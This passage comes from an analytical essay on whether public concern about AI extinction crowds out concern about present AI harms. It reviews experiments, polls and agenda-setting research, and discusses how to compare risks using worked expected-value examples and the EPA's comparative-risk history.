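Many displacement arguments fail because the author gives the premises of one argument and draws the conclusion of another. Acemoglu's 2021 article describes present harms that partly support the priority argument, but his advice to stop worrying about superintelligence depends on denial, which he barely argues for. Someone who tells a campaigner against biased software to stop because extinction would be worse makes the same mistake in reverse. The severity of extinction might justify moving a grant, but it isn't evidence that the software is fair.

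## Does worry about one AI risk reduce worry about another?

Researchers can at least partly test the causal claim in the crowding-out argument. The most direct test appears in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

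### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with some opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms to society, and a third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

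Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The 3,000 Americans in Study 1 rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. The 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2 therefore rated the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and, separately, its impact if it happened. The 4,800 Americans in Study 3 rated capability, likelihood and impact.

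The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale, with the P value in brackets. A P value is the chance of a result at least that far from zero if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. These values are adjusted for multiple testing, because testing many hypotheses (Hoes and Gilardi registered 69) will produce a few apparent effects by luck.

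| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
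| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not reliably make them less concerned about immediate harms. In Study 1, the headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. This was the only effect on immediate risks that remained significant after the adjustment.

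One result favours the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. This only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves some weight, but in the larger Study 3 the difference went the other way. The two estimates are further apart than sampling error would easily explain. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. Either difference between the studies might help explain the conflicting results.

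Study 3's unadjusted P values imply that an average fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for any of the three ratings of immediate risks, though a smaller distraction effect is still possible. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi describe those results as a lack of "consistent evidence" for distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

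### From one reader to a newsroom

The experiments measured how people felt after reading five headlines once. Months of coverage might have a different effect, either because people lose interest or because they gradually come to think of AI as a single subject. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate every risk highly, but a legislator with limited time can't give every risk full attention.

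The control group read nothing, so the experiments show the effect of adding extinction headlines to what a person reads. Critics such as Buolamwini are concerned that extinction replaces present harms in coverage. If an editor runs a story on superintelligence instead of one on hiring software, readers never learn about the software, and their concern about it stays low even though the superintelligence story didn't reduce it. An experiment on readers can't detect this effect, because it comes from the editor's choice of which story to run.

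When the paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, made a similar distinction between a version about individual opinions and a version about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He had concluded more than a year earlier that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and he thought events had not supported the version about coalitions either. The evidence for his judgement about coalitions comes from what governments did, which the experiments don't address.

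The regression results in Hoes and Gilardi's paper also cover only how extinction headlines affected concern about immediate harms. They don't cover how headlines about immediate harms affected concern about extinction, so they can't be used to support or refute the complaint that talk of bias distracts from extinction.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists studied whether worry about one threat reduces worry about others. Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in the 1990s to explain changes in environmental concern. According to this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support it, since concern about climate change had fallen. The rival hypothesis, affect generalization, is that fear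 of one threat can raise concern about another.

Covid-19 was an unusually good test of this question because it created an enormous new worry within weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Participants became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid-19.

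Public discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in the months after it began. Google searches on environmental issues rose sharply after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 but had fallen to new lows by the following summer, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020).

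Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Weber, who originated the hypothesis, co-wrote the paper, which provides some of the best evidence against it. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, a pattern that an earlier poster on the project (Sisco, 2020) described as "worry begets worry". People's belief that the threats were related did not fully explain this pattern.

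Other evidence suggests that one worry can reduce another. Another analysis of Twitter found that tweets about climate change contained less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. The researchers took this as support for a finite pool of worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence as mixed and mentions work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. But the surveys asked people directly how worried they were, and the tone of a tweet is a poor guide to that.

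The climate findings may not carry over to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020, which would explain why concern about it held up during a pandemic after falling during a recession. Opinions about AI are newer and may be easier to shift. However, AI bias and extinction from AI have far more in common than a virus and climate change do, so worry about one could spread more readily to the other. In Study 1, extinction headlines also made AI seem more capable of immediate harms, which fits that idea, but Study 3 supported it only weakly.

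Distinguishing worry from attention helps in judging the distraction argument. Attention to climate change fell by more than half on British Twitter while concern barely changed. A survey could therefore find that people worry about biased software as much as ever in a year when nobody discusses it.

### Competition for space in the news

Research on agenda-setting, the news media's influence on which issues people consider important, deals with attention more directly. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, a well-known statement of the zero-sum view, Zhu (1992) argued that a new issue reaches the public agenda only at the expense of others. A network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times had room for about eight. Cable channels added airtime, but audiences still had the same number of hours in the day. People named no more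 than four or five important issues on average, even when pollsters set no limit.

Zhu turned this idea into a model in which news coverage moves people from one concern to another:

*change in concern about an issue = b × (news about the issue × concern about its rivals) − c × (news about its rivals × concern about the issue)*

The variables on the right are from the previous period, and Zhu estimated b and c from the data. The first part is recruitment, in which coverage of an issue draws in people who were worried about something else. The second part is defection, in which coverage of competing issues draws people away.

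Zhu tested the model on the three problems that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. Zhu combined 16 opinion polls with 48 weeks of front pages and evening newscasts. Public concern shifted between the deficit and the war, as the theory predicts. It moved toward the deficit when the federal government shut down in October 1990, and toward the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American-led forces built up.

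The recession was an exception, because news about the deficit or the war raised concern about it. Zhu thought this was probably because reporters speculated about how each would affect the economy. Zhu still considered competition the general rule, since four of the six relationships ran in the predicted direction, though two of those four were not statistically significant.

The recession is the most interesting case for AI because a story about one problem raised concern about another when reporters explained how they were linked. A report on a laboratory's weak safety practices could also raise concern about fraud or privacy if the reporter mentioned them, while a report about a distant machine uprising probably wouldn't. On this view, whether two AI risks compete for concern depends partly on how journalists write about them.

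Zhu's result has three limitations. The three issues made up only 40 percent of the public's answers, so the model left out most of what people might have been worrying about instead. Zhu also warned that totals for the whole public may hide what individuals do. Finally, the polls asked for "the most important problem facing the country", so someone who named the war usually didn't name the deficit, even if they were as worried about the deficit as before. Some of the competition Zhu measured between issues therefore came from asking people for a single problem.

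Later work has mostly supported Zhu. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), Winson Peng and Jonathan Zhu studied about 60 years of the American public agenda and found that competition between issues prevailed over cooperation and simple coexistence.

Most of this research concerns issues as unrelated as a war and a budget. If AI counts as a single issue, a wave of stories about extinction may take attention from inflation or immigration and leave AI's present harms with as much as before, or more. Findings on closely related subjects are mixed. Zhu cites research on news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either had no connection with coverage of the others or reinforced it. But after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the government's part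 in the disaster displaced attention to the ferry's owner in news, blogs and tweets. The government and the owner were rival targets for blame in one story, which resembles the dispute over whether to fear rogue machines or the companies that build them.

### Searches and followers in 2023

Before Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the main evidence on attention to AI risks was the December 2023 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues relied on. Its author disclosed working in AI governance and being closer to the safety community than to the ethics community. The post covered Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics: four subjects (such as algorithmic bias), five AI ethics advocates and five organisations.

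Searches for most of these topics rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. The rise alone proves little, because ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, and searches might have risen further without the warnings. The author therefore used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and topics such as algorithmic bias. The model holds general interest constant and treats any remaining association as the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic.

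For ten of the 14 topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for the linguist Emily Bender, at 0.4 standard deviations, and for the Algorithmic Justice League, at 0.3. For copyright it was −0.3, with a 95 percent interval from −0.44 to −0.10. The post treats copyright as the one possible exception to its reassuring conclusion, but the table also shows a small negative effect on searches for "AI ethics", of −0.1, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. Of the 14 topics, "AI ethics" comes closest to covering all the concerns that the warnings supposedly crowded out. Still, searches for it had risen by one standard deviation, so at most the warnings made the rise smaller.

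None of these estimates is strong evidence. The model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both sides, but one congressional hearing could lead people to search for extinction and bias on the same day. The topic of copyright also covers far more than AI. The author admitted that the model was not accurate and called the evidence weak.

The post also includes Twitter follower counts. AI ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after the extinction coverage than before it, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump around that time. But all three were prominent critics of the extinction story, so the jumps may reflect interest in that dispute rather than in biased software.

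### Which message mobilises people?

Campaigners have tested which AI risks move people to act, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Several of them work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and wanted to know whether saying so helps to build that public pressure.

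The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

Overall, messages about jobs came first, messages about children second, and messages about existential risk last. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics". Jobs also have a weakness as a campaign theme, because people in focus groups cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought that retraining was their own responsibility.

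This result helps campaigners decide which message to lead with, but it doesn't show whether hearing one message weakens another. Respondents had to choose the most compelling message, so someone who found both the jobs and extinction messages alarming could still pick only one. To test for crowding out, researchers would have to show the extinction message to some people and not to others, then ask both groups about jobs, as Hoes and Gilardi did with immediate harms.

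If extinction messages bore most people, they do little to help the campaign against extinction or to harm the campaign for jobs. A gripping message would be more likely to take attention from other subjects. The critics' complaint that the extinction story "hijacks" attention is therefore in some tension with the finding that it is the least compelling of six.

Campaigners have another reason not to treat the choice of message as decisive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of research in which people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The researchers had tried to raise that worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

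### After the warnings of September 2026

The surge in talk of extinction after Coxon's resignation exposed people to much more of it than five headlines would. If concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, polls since then should show less concern about present harms. This is a rough test, because pollsters seldom repeat a question at the right moments, and small changes in wording can affect the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer when a pollster offers one. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

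*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In it, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. So people who had just heard a great deal about extinction were about as pessimistic as before about AI's everyday effects. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents.

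*Jobs.* The polls don't show whether concern about jobs rose, fell or stayed the same after the surge, because they asked different questions. In Gallup (2026), 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In a March 2026 poll reported in Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. In October, after the surge, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, which is a stronger claim than that there will be fewer of them. The figures do rule out a collapse in concern, and almost twice as many people in the October poll saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction (33 percent).

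Opposition to data centres was already growing before the surge. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in June and July. In October, ABC News reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and that even more opposed them in their own communities. The question wording differs again, but there is no sign that worry about extinction reduced concern about data centres, and opposition may well have kept rising.

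In March 2026, 79 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, and 41 percent about a technology ending the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. No pollster appears to have repeated the question about children since September, and nobody seems to have published a count of news stories or searches on jobs, data centres or children for the same months. The lack of such counts is a serious gap, because the pandemic research suggests that attention would fall first and that opinion polls would miss the drop.

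Differences between political parties are also some evidence against the idea that worry about extinction reduces worry about AI's other effects. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. If that concern reduced other worries, Democrats should now be less worried than Republicans about AI's other effects. But in the October poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40 percent against 24) and greater economic inequality (66 percent against 36). This doesn't prove that one worry increases the other, since Democrats may simply distrust AI companies more, or care more about inequality whatever its cause.

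## How can two AI harms be put on one scale?

A foundation with a single budget has to choose between AI risks, even if worry about one doesn't reduce worry about another. According to the priority argument, it should move money to the favoured risk because that risk is larger or more urgent. To check this, someone has to measure the harms of, say, biased court software and human extinction in the same units.

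### What goes into a ranking

The size of a harm depends on how badly it affects each person, how many people it affects and how likely it is. Severity is especially hard to compare because AI harms differ in kind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to put 24 AI risks on one scale with the help of 272 experts. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or led to the global collapse of democracy.

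These thresholds imply an exchange rate between lives and money that varies by level. One death is equivalent to $100,000 at the bottom of the catastrophic level, while one casualty is equivalent to $1 million at the bottom of the "substantial" level. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also ask, without answering, how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression.

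A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed method for assessing AI risks, lets users rank the affected groups. Its sample ranking puts the general public highest, then workers, then artists, but users can change it. A ranking doesn't show how much more one group's harm counts than another's, so it can't determine whether a serious harm to a thousand workers outranks a mild one to a million members of the public.

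Timing also affects the comparison. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as dangers already present. But a distant harm can be urgent if the work against it takes decades, or if decisions made now will limit what people can do later.

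Some harms also leave more room for correction than others. A court can stop using biased software, though it can't give back the months someone spent in jail because of it. After extinction, nobody would be left to correct anything. People can learn by trial and error how to reduce the harm from biased software, but they can't learn how to prevent extinction that way, which is a reason to start work on prevention before the evidence is complete.

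### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A present harm is equivalent to 10,000 deaths a year for ten years, or 100,000 deaths in total. A catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive has a 1 percent chance of happening in those ten years. Its expected harm is 8 billion × 0.01, or 80 million deaths, which is 800 times the present harm.

The two are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 100,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000. Below that, the ranking flips.

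| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Compared with the present harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 800 times larger |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | Equal |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 12.5 times smaller |

Calling the catastrophe "unlikely" therefore doesn't settle the ranking, since the word could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

The result also depends on choices made before the arithmetic. Suppose the present harm is a million wrongful imprisonments a year. If 100 of them count as one death, the harm equals the 10,000 lives a year in the example. If only ten do, the harm is ten times larger and the break-even chance rises to 1 in 8,000.

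The two estimates also have to cover the same period. If the 1 percent applied to a whole century, it should be compared with a century of the present harm, not ten years. At the same rate, the present harm would kill a million people in that time, and the expected death toll of the catastrophe would be 80 times larger instead of 800.

The example counts only people alive today. Some people also count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out, which can make extinction outweigh every other problem. Adding even ten future people for each person now alive would lower the break-even chance to 1 in 880,000. Others hold that the world is no worse for lacking people who never existed.

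### What the next $10 million would achieve

Expected harm measures the whole problem, but a funder needs to know how much good its next grant would do, or its marginal value. Suppose $10 million would save 1,000 lives from the present harm. To save more lives in expectation, the same sum would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 1,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 in 10 million. A cut of that size would take the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999875 percent, a change nobody can measure.

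The size of the risk still matters, because it limits how many lives the grant could save. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the grant has to remove only 1/80,000 of that risk to save as many lives, on average, as it would if spent on the present harm. If the chance is 1 in a million, the grant has to remove an eighth of the risk. If the chance is below 1 in 8 million, even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives, on average, than spending the money on the present harm.

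A larger programme is easier to think about. At $10,000 a life, $1 billion would end the present harm. Suppose the same billion could instead fund research that, if it succeeded, would halve the 1 percent risk and save 40 million lives in expectation. The research would be the better choice if its chance of success were above 1 in 400. People can at least argue about whether the chance is that high, but they would still be guessing. The research might also backfire, for example by helping someone build dangerous systems sooner, and an equal chance of doing that much damage would cancel the benefit.

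Funders could check the figure for the present harm more easily, for instance by comparing courts that had replaced their software to courts that had kept it. Seeing what worked would help them improve the next grant, but it doesn't show that the measurable project does more good. The example also suggests why a very large funder might pay for both, since after the first billion, more spending on the present harm would achieve nothing.

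### Big bang, low bar

People who can't estimate a risk's probability still have to decide whether to ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposes that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He hopes the title will remind people of this rule, as "correlation is not causation" reminds them of a rule in statistics.

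His main target is the June 2023 editorial in Nature, whose headline told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editorial included the distraction argument's complaints about investment and the dominance of technology executives. It also argued, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, that the doomsday story encourages countries to race to develop AI, which weakens calls for regulation and produces new military technology that makes a catastrophic conflict more likely. The editorial called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them.

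Price takes no side on how likely extinction is. He argues that leading scientists in the field, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, consider the danger real, and that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as they should be before dismissing a threat to eight billion people. He also objects to the phrase "fearmongering narratives" and to the editorial's comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

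Price is right that anyone who tells the public to stop talking about a risk should have some reason to think the risk is small. But much of the editorial's case is about the effects of talking about extinction. An editor could want specialists to study extinction and still think that headlines about it do more harm than good. The editorial's point about war is also a warning of catastrophe, so Price's low bar applies to it too, and people should take seriously the possibility that talk of extinction makes a war more likely.

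*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier and blunter version of the criticism, called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. A year later, Price accepted that time and money are finite and that people have to choose, though he still thought the two kinds of risk belonged together. A funder can therefore use a low bar to decide which risks to consider, but not how to divide limited money among them.

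Price uses commercial aviation to show how low the acceptable risk should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

It isn't clear what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. It could be the release of one model, a year of AI development or the whole transition to superintelligence, and a limit of 1 in 10 million would be far stricter for the whole transition than for one release. The comparison also fails to distinguish the level of risk that people should accept from the level that deserves their attention. Someone could investigate a risk thoroughly and then decide to accept it.

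The limit is surprisingly lenient when judged by expected harm. If a serious accident kills 100 people, which is another invented figure, the expected toll of a single flight is 0.00001 deaths. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction has an expected toll of 800 deaths. The chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 800 trillion to match the flight. Price calls the aviation figure only an upper bound, so this doesn't contradict him. But nobody could show that any powerful new technology was that safe, so a limit set this way would forbid every one.

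Price also argues that the burden of proof is much heavier for those who want to set extinction aside than for those who warn of it. He borrows examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people for heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one is far worse than testing someone who isn't. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Since wrongly dismissing a real threat of extinction would be worse than missing a heart attack or convicting an innocent person, Price thinks the case for dismissing it has to be exceptionally strong.

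This works well when the precaution is as minor as a blood test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people use high estimates of extinction risk to justify restrictions on freedom, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. Unlike Price, they hold that anyone who wants such restrictions must first justify the estimates. The criminal court example supports their position better than Price's, because courts demand strong proof before they take away someone's liberty.

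Both sides can be right, because the burden of proof should depend on what someone proposes to do. Price's rule is enough to justify a modest research programme. Halting AI development needs much better evidence, because it would sacrifice a great deal for nothing if the danger turned out to be unreal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad likewise asks for an argument as strong as the policy concern it supports. He examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power is useful for nearly any goal. He replies that money is useful for many goals too, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it. To establish an existential risk, someone would have to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this. His criticism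 is a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk is negligible. A reader who lowered their estimate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would still put the risk far above the break-even chance in the worked example.

One objection is named after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Similarly, if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster.

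Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim "are very far from tiny", and that decision-makers can rely on the expertise of those who give the warning. If the chance of extinction is a few percent, his reply works, since nobody calls it a mugging when an engineer reports a 3 percent chance that a bridge will collapse. But the reply depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Someone who lacks good evidence for a figure that high and argues only that nobody can prove the chance is below 1 in 10 million is much closer to the stranger in the story.

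Counting only people now alive also gives some protection against letting tiny chances of huge stakes decide the comparison. The stranger can keep raising the reward, but extinction can't kill more than 8 billion people, so in the worked example catastrophe doesn't come first if its chance is below 1 in 80,000. That protection is lost if the count includes an unlimited number of future lives.

### Reasons to refuse a single scale

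Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to estimate from, and no theory is good enough to calculate the chance. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that survey estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

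A forecaster's success on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of detecting that the other is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster with an excellent record could therefore say 1 percent when the truth was 1 in a million, and in the worked example that error alone would reverse the ranking.

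Price answers that people often have to act on rough probabilities. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned against launching in freezing weather, although they had no large statistical trials to back them up. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Rough expert judgement was much better than nothing in that case. But Price acknowledges that the engineers who gave the warning had designed the rocket boosters, whereas nobody has yet designed the superintelligence that worries researchers.

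A government that won't estimate the probability of extinction must still decide how much to spend on preventing it. If it spends nothing, it acts as if the risk were small or the money would be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. That is a sensible way to choose among cheap measures, but it rules out any measure that is justified only if the risk is substantial. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Predicting whether the risk would rise or fall takes less evidence than estimating a precise number, but it still takes some, and their doubts about forecasting apply here too.

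*Justice and rights.* Someone jailed because of faulty software has a complaint against the court, and the complaint is no weaker if the money for fixing the software went to preventing extinction. Adding up lives leaves this out, because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. On this view, the court must treat defendants fairly before it ranks anything. Likewise, a developer that has harmed its users owes them a remedy, however much it spends on other risks. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for dealing with them.

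Rights aren't always a reason to put present harms first, though. Extinction would also violate the rights of billions of people who never agreed to the risk. And a foundation that has wronged nobody still has to decide which of two good projects to fund. The objection is therefore much stronger when a company or court uses a ranking to excuse its own conduct than when a donor uses one to choose between applicants.

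The worked example assumes that the present harm stays constant and doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. If the harm grew by 20 percent a year instead, it would cause about 260,000 deaths over ten years. It might also make the catastrophe more likely. Price and Connelly suggest, for example, that if addictive algorithms are contributing to a mental health crisis, they will make every other threat harder to deal with. If the steady harm in the worked example also raised the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 80,000, it would be twice as bad.

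Rankings can easily miss such effects. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts 24 separate risks, although some, such as disinformation and declining trust in institutions, are connected. They suspect that experts find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a slow social change that ends just as badly. That could push gradual harms down the list for reasons unrelated to their size.

### Ranking risks or ranking solutions

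A similar dispute took place in American environmental policy in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress had passed more than a dozen major laws, each aimed at a different problem, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made little effort to compare those problems. According to EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), about 75 of the agency's senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems in 1986 and 1987, in a report called *Unfinished Business*. They judged each problem on four separate scales instead of one: cancer, other health risks, ecological damage, and welfare (losses such as property damage).

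EPA's spending didn't match its officials' judgments of risk. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, gave the example of hazardous waste sites, which received extensive public attention and federal money although EPA officials considered them relatively low in risk. Indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less, although the officials thought they were more dangerous. GAO attributed this partly to laws that left the agency little freedom to set priorities across different problems. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) also lists political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data as causes.

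The mismatch doesn't prove that the agency was wasting money. Its staff had ranked the risks that remained after existing controls, and as *Unfinished Business* pointed out, a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. Likewise, if nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic, the danger may be small, or the safeguards may be working. If the safeguards are working, cutting them because the harm ranked low could make a pandemic more likely.

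William Reilly, who became head of the agency in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to review the rankings and merge them as far as possible. The board's first recommendation was to target the best opportunities for reducing risk, which is a rule about marginal value. Its fifth was based on size: focus the budget on the problems that pose the most serious risks. Following the two rules can lead to different choices of project, as the $10 million example shows. The board also recommended giving ecological risk as much importance as risk to human health. This was partly a judgement about values, so more data could not have settled it.

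Reilly used the board's report to start a national debate. EPA Journal (1991) asked whether Congress and the agency should use comparative risk to set priorities, and whether the science was good enough. *Worst Things First?*, a 1994 book edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, collected arguments from both sides. Supporters of ranking thought it would direct limited money to the greatest dangers. Some critics wanted the agency to start from solutions, such as preventing pollution at its source or encouraging cleaner technology. Others wanted it to start from justice for the most polluted communities.

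The critics had a good point about solutions. A list of risks treats each problem separately, but a factory that changes its process may get rid of several pollutants at once, including some that wouldn't rank near the top. The list also doesn't show how easy each problem is to fix. But ranking solutions doesn't avoid the difficulties of ranking risks, because someone still has to estimate how harmful the pollutants are, as well as what the change would cost and whether it would work.

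People can also use rankings for purposes their authors didn't choose. According to LSU Law, people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used *Unfinished Business* as a "cudgel".

AI researchers are still mostly ranking risks. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how severe each risk would be if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it, but deliberately didn't specify the efforts. The estimates fell for all 24 risks, and the estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that had started highest. This might mean that those risks are easier to reduce, or only that their estimates had further to fall, and the study can't show which. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate study of how well particular measures would work, which is close to what some of the EPA's critics wanted.

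## What do surveys of experts and the public say about the ranking?

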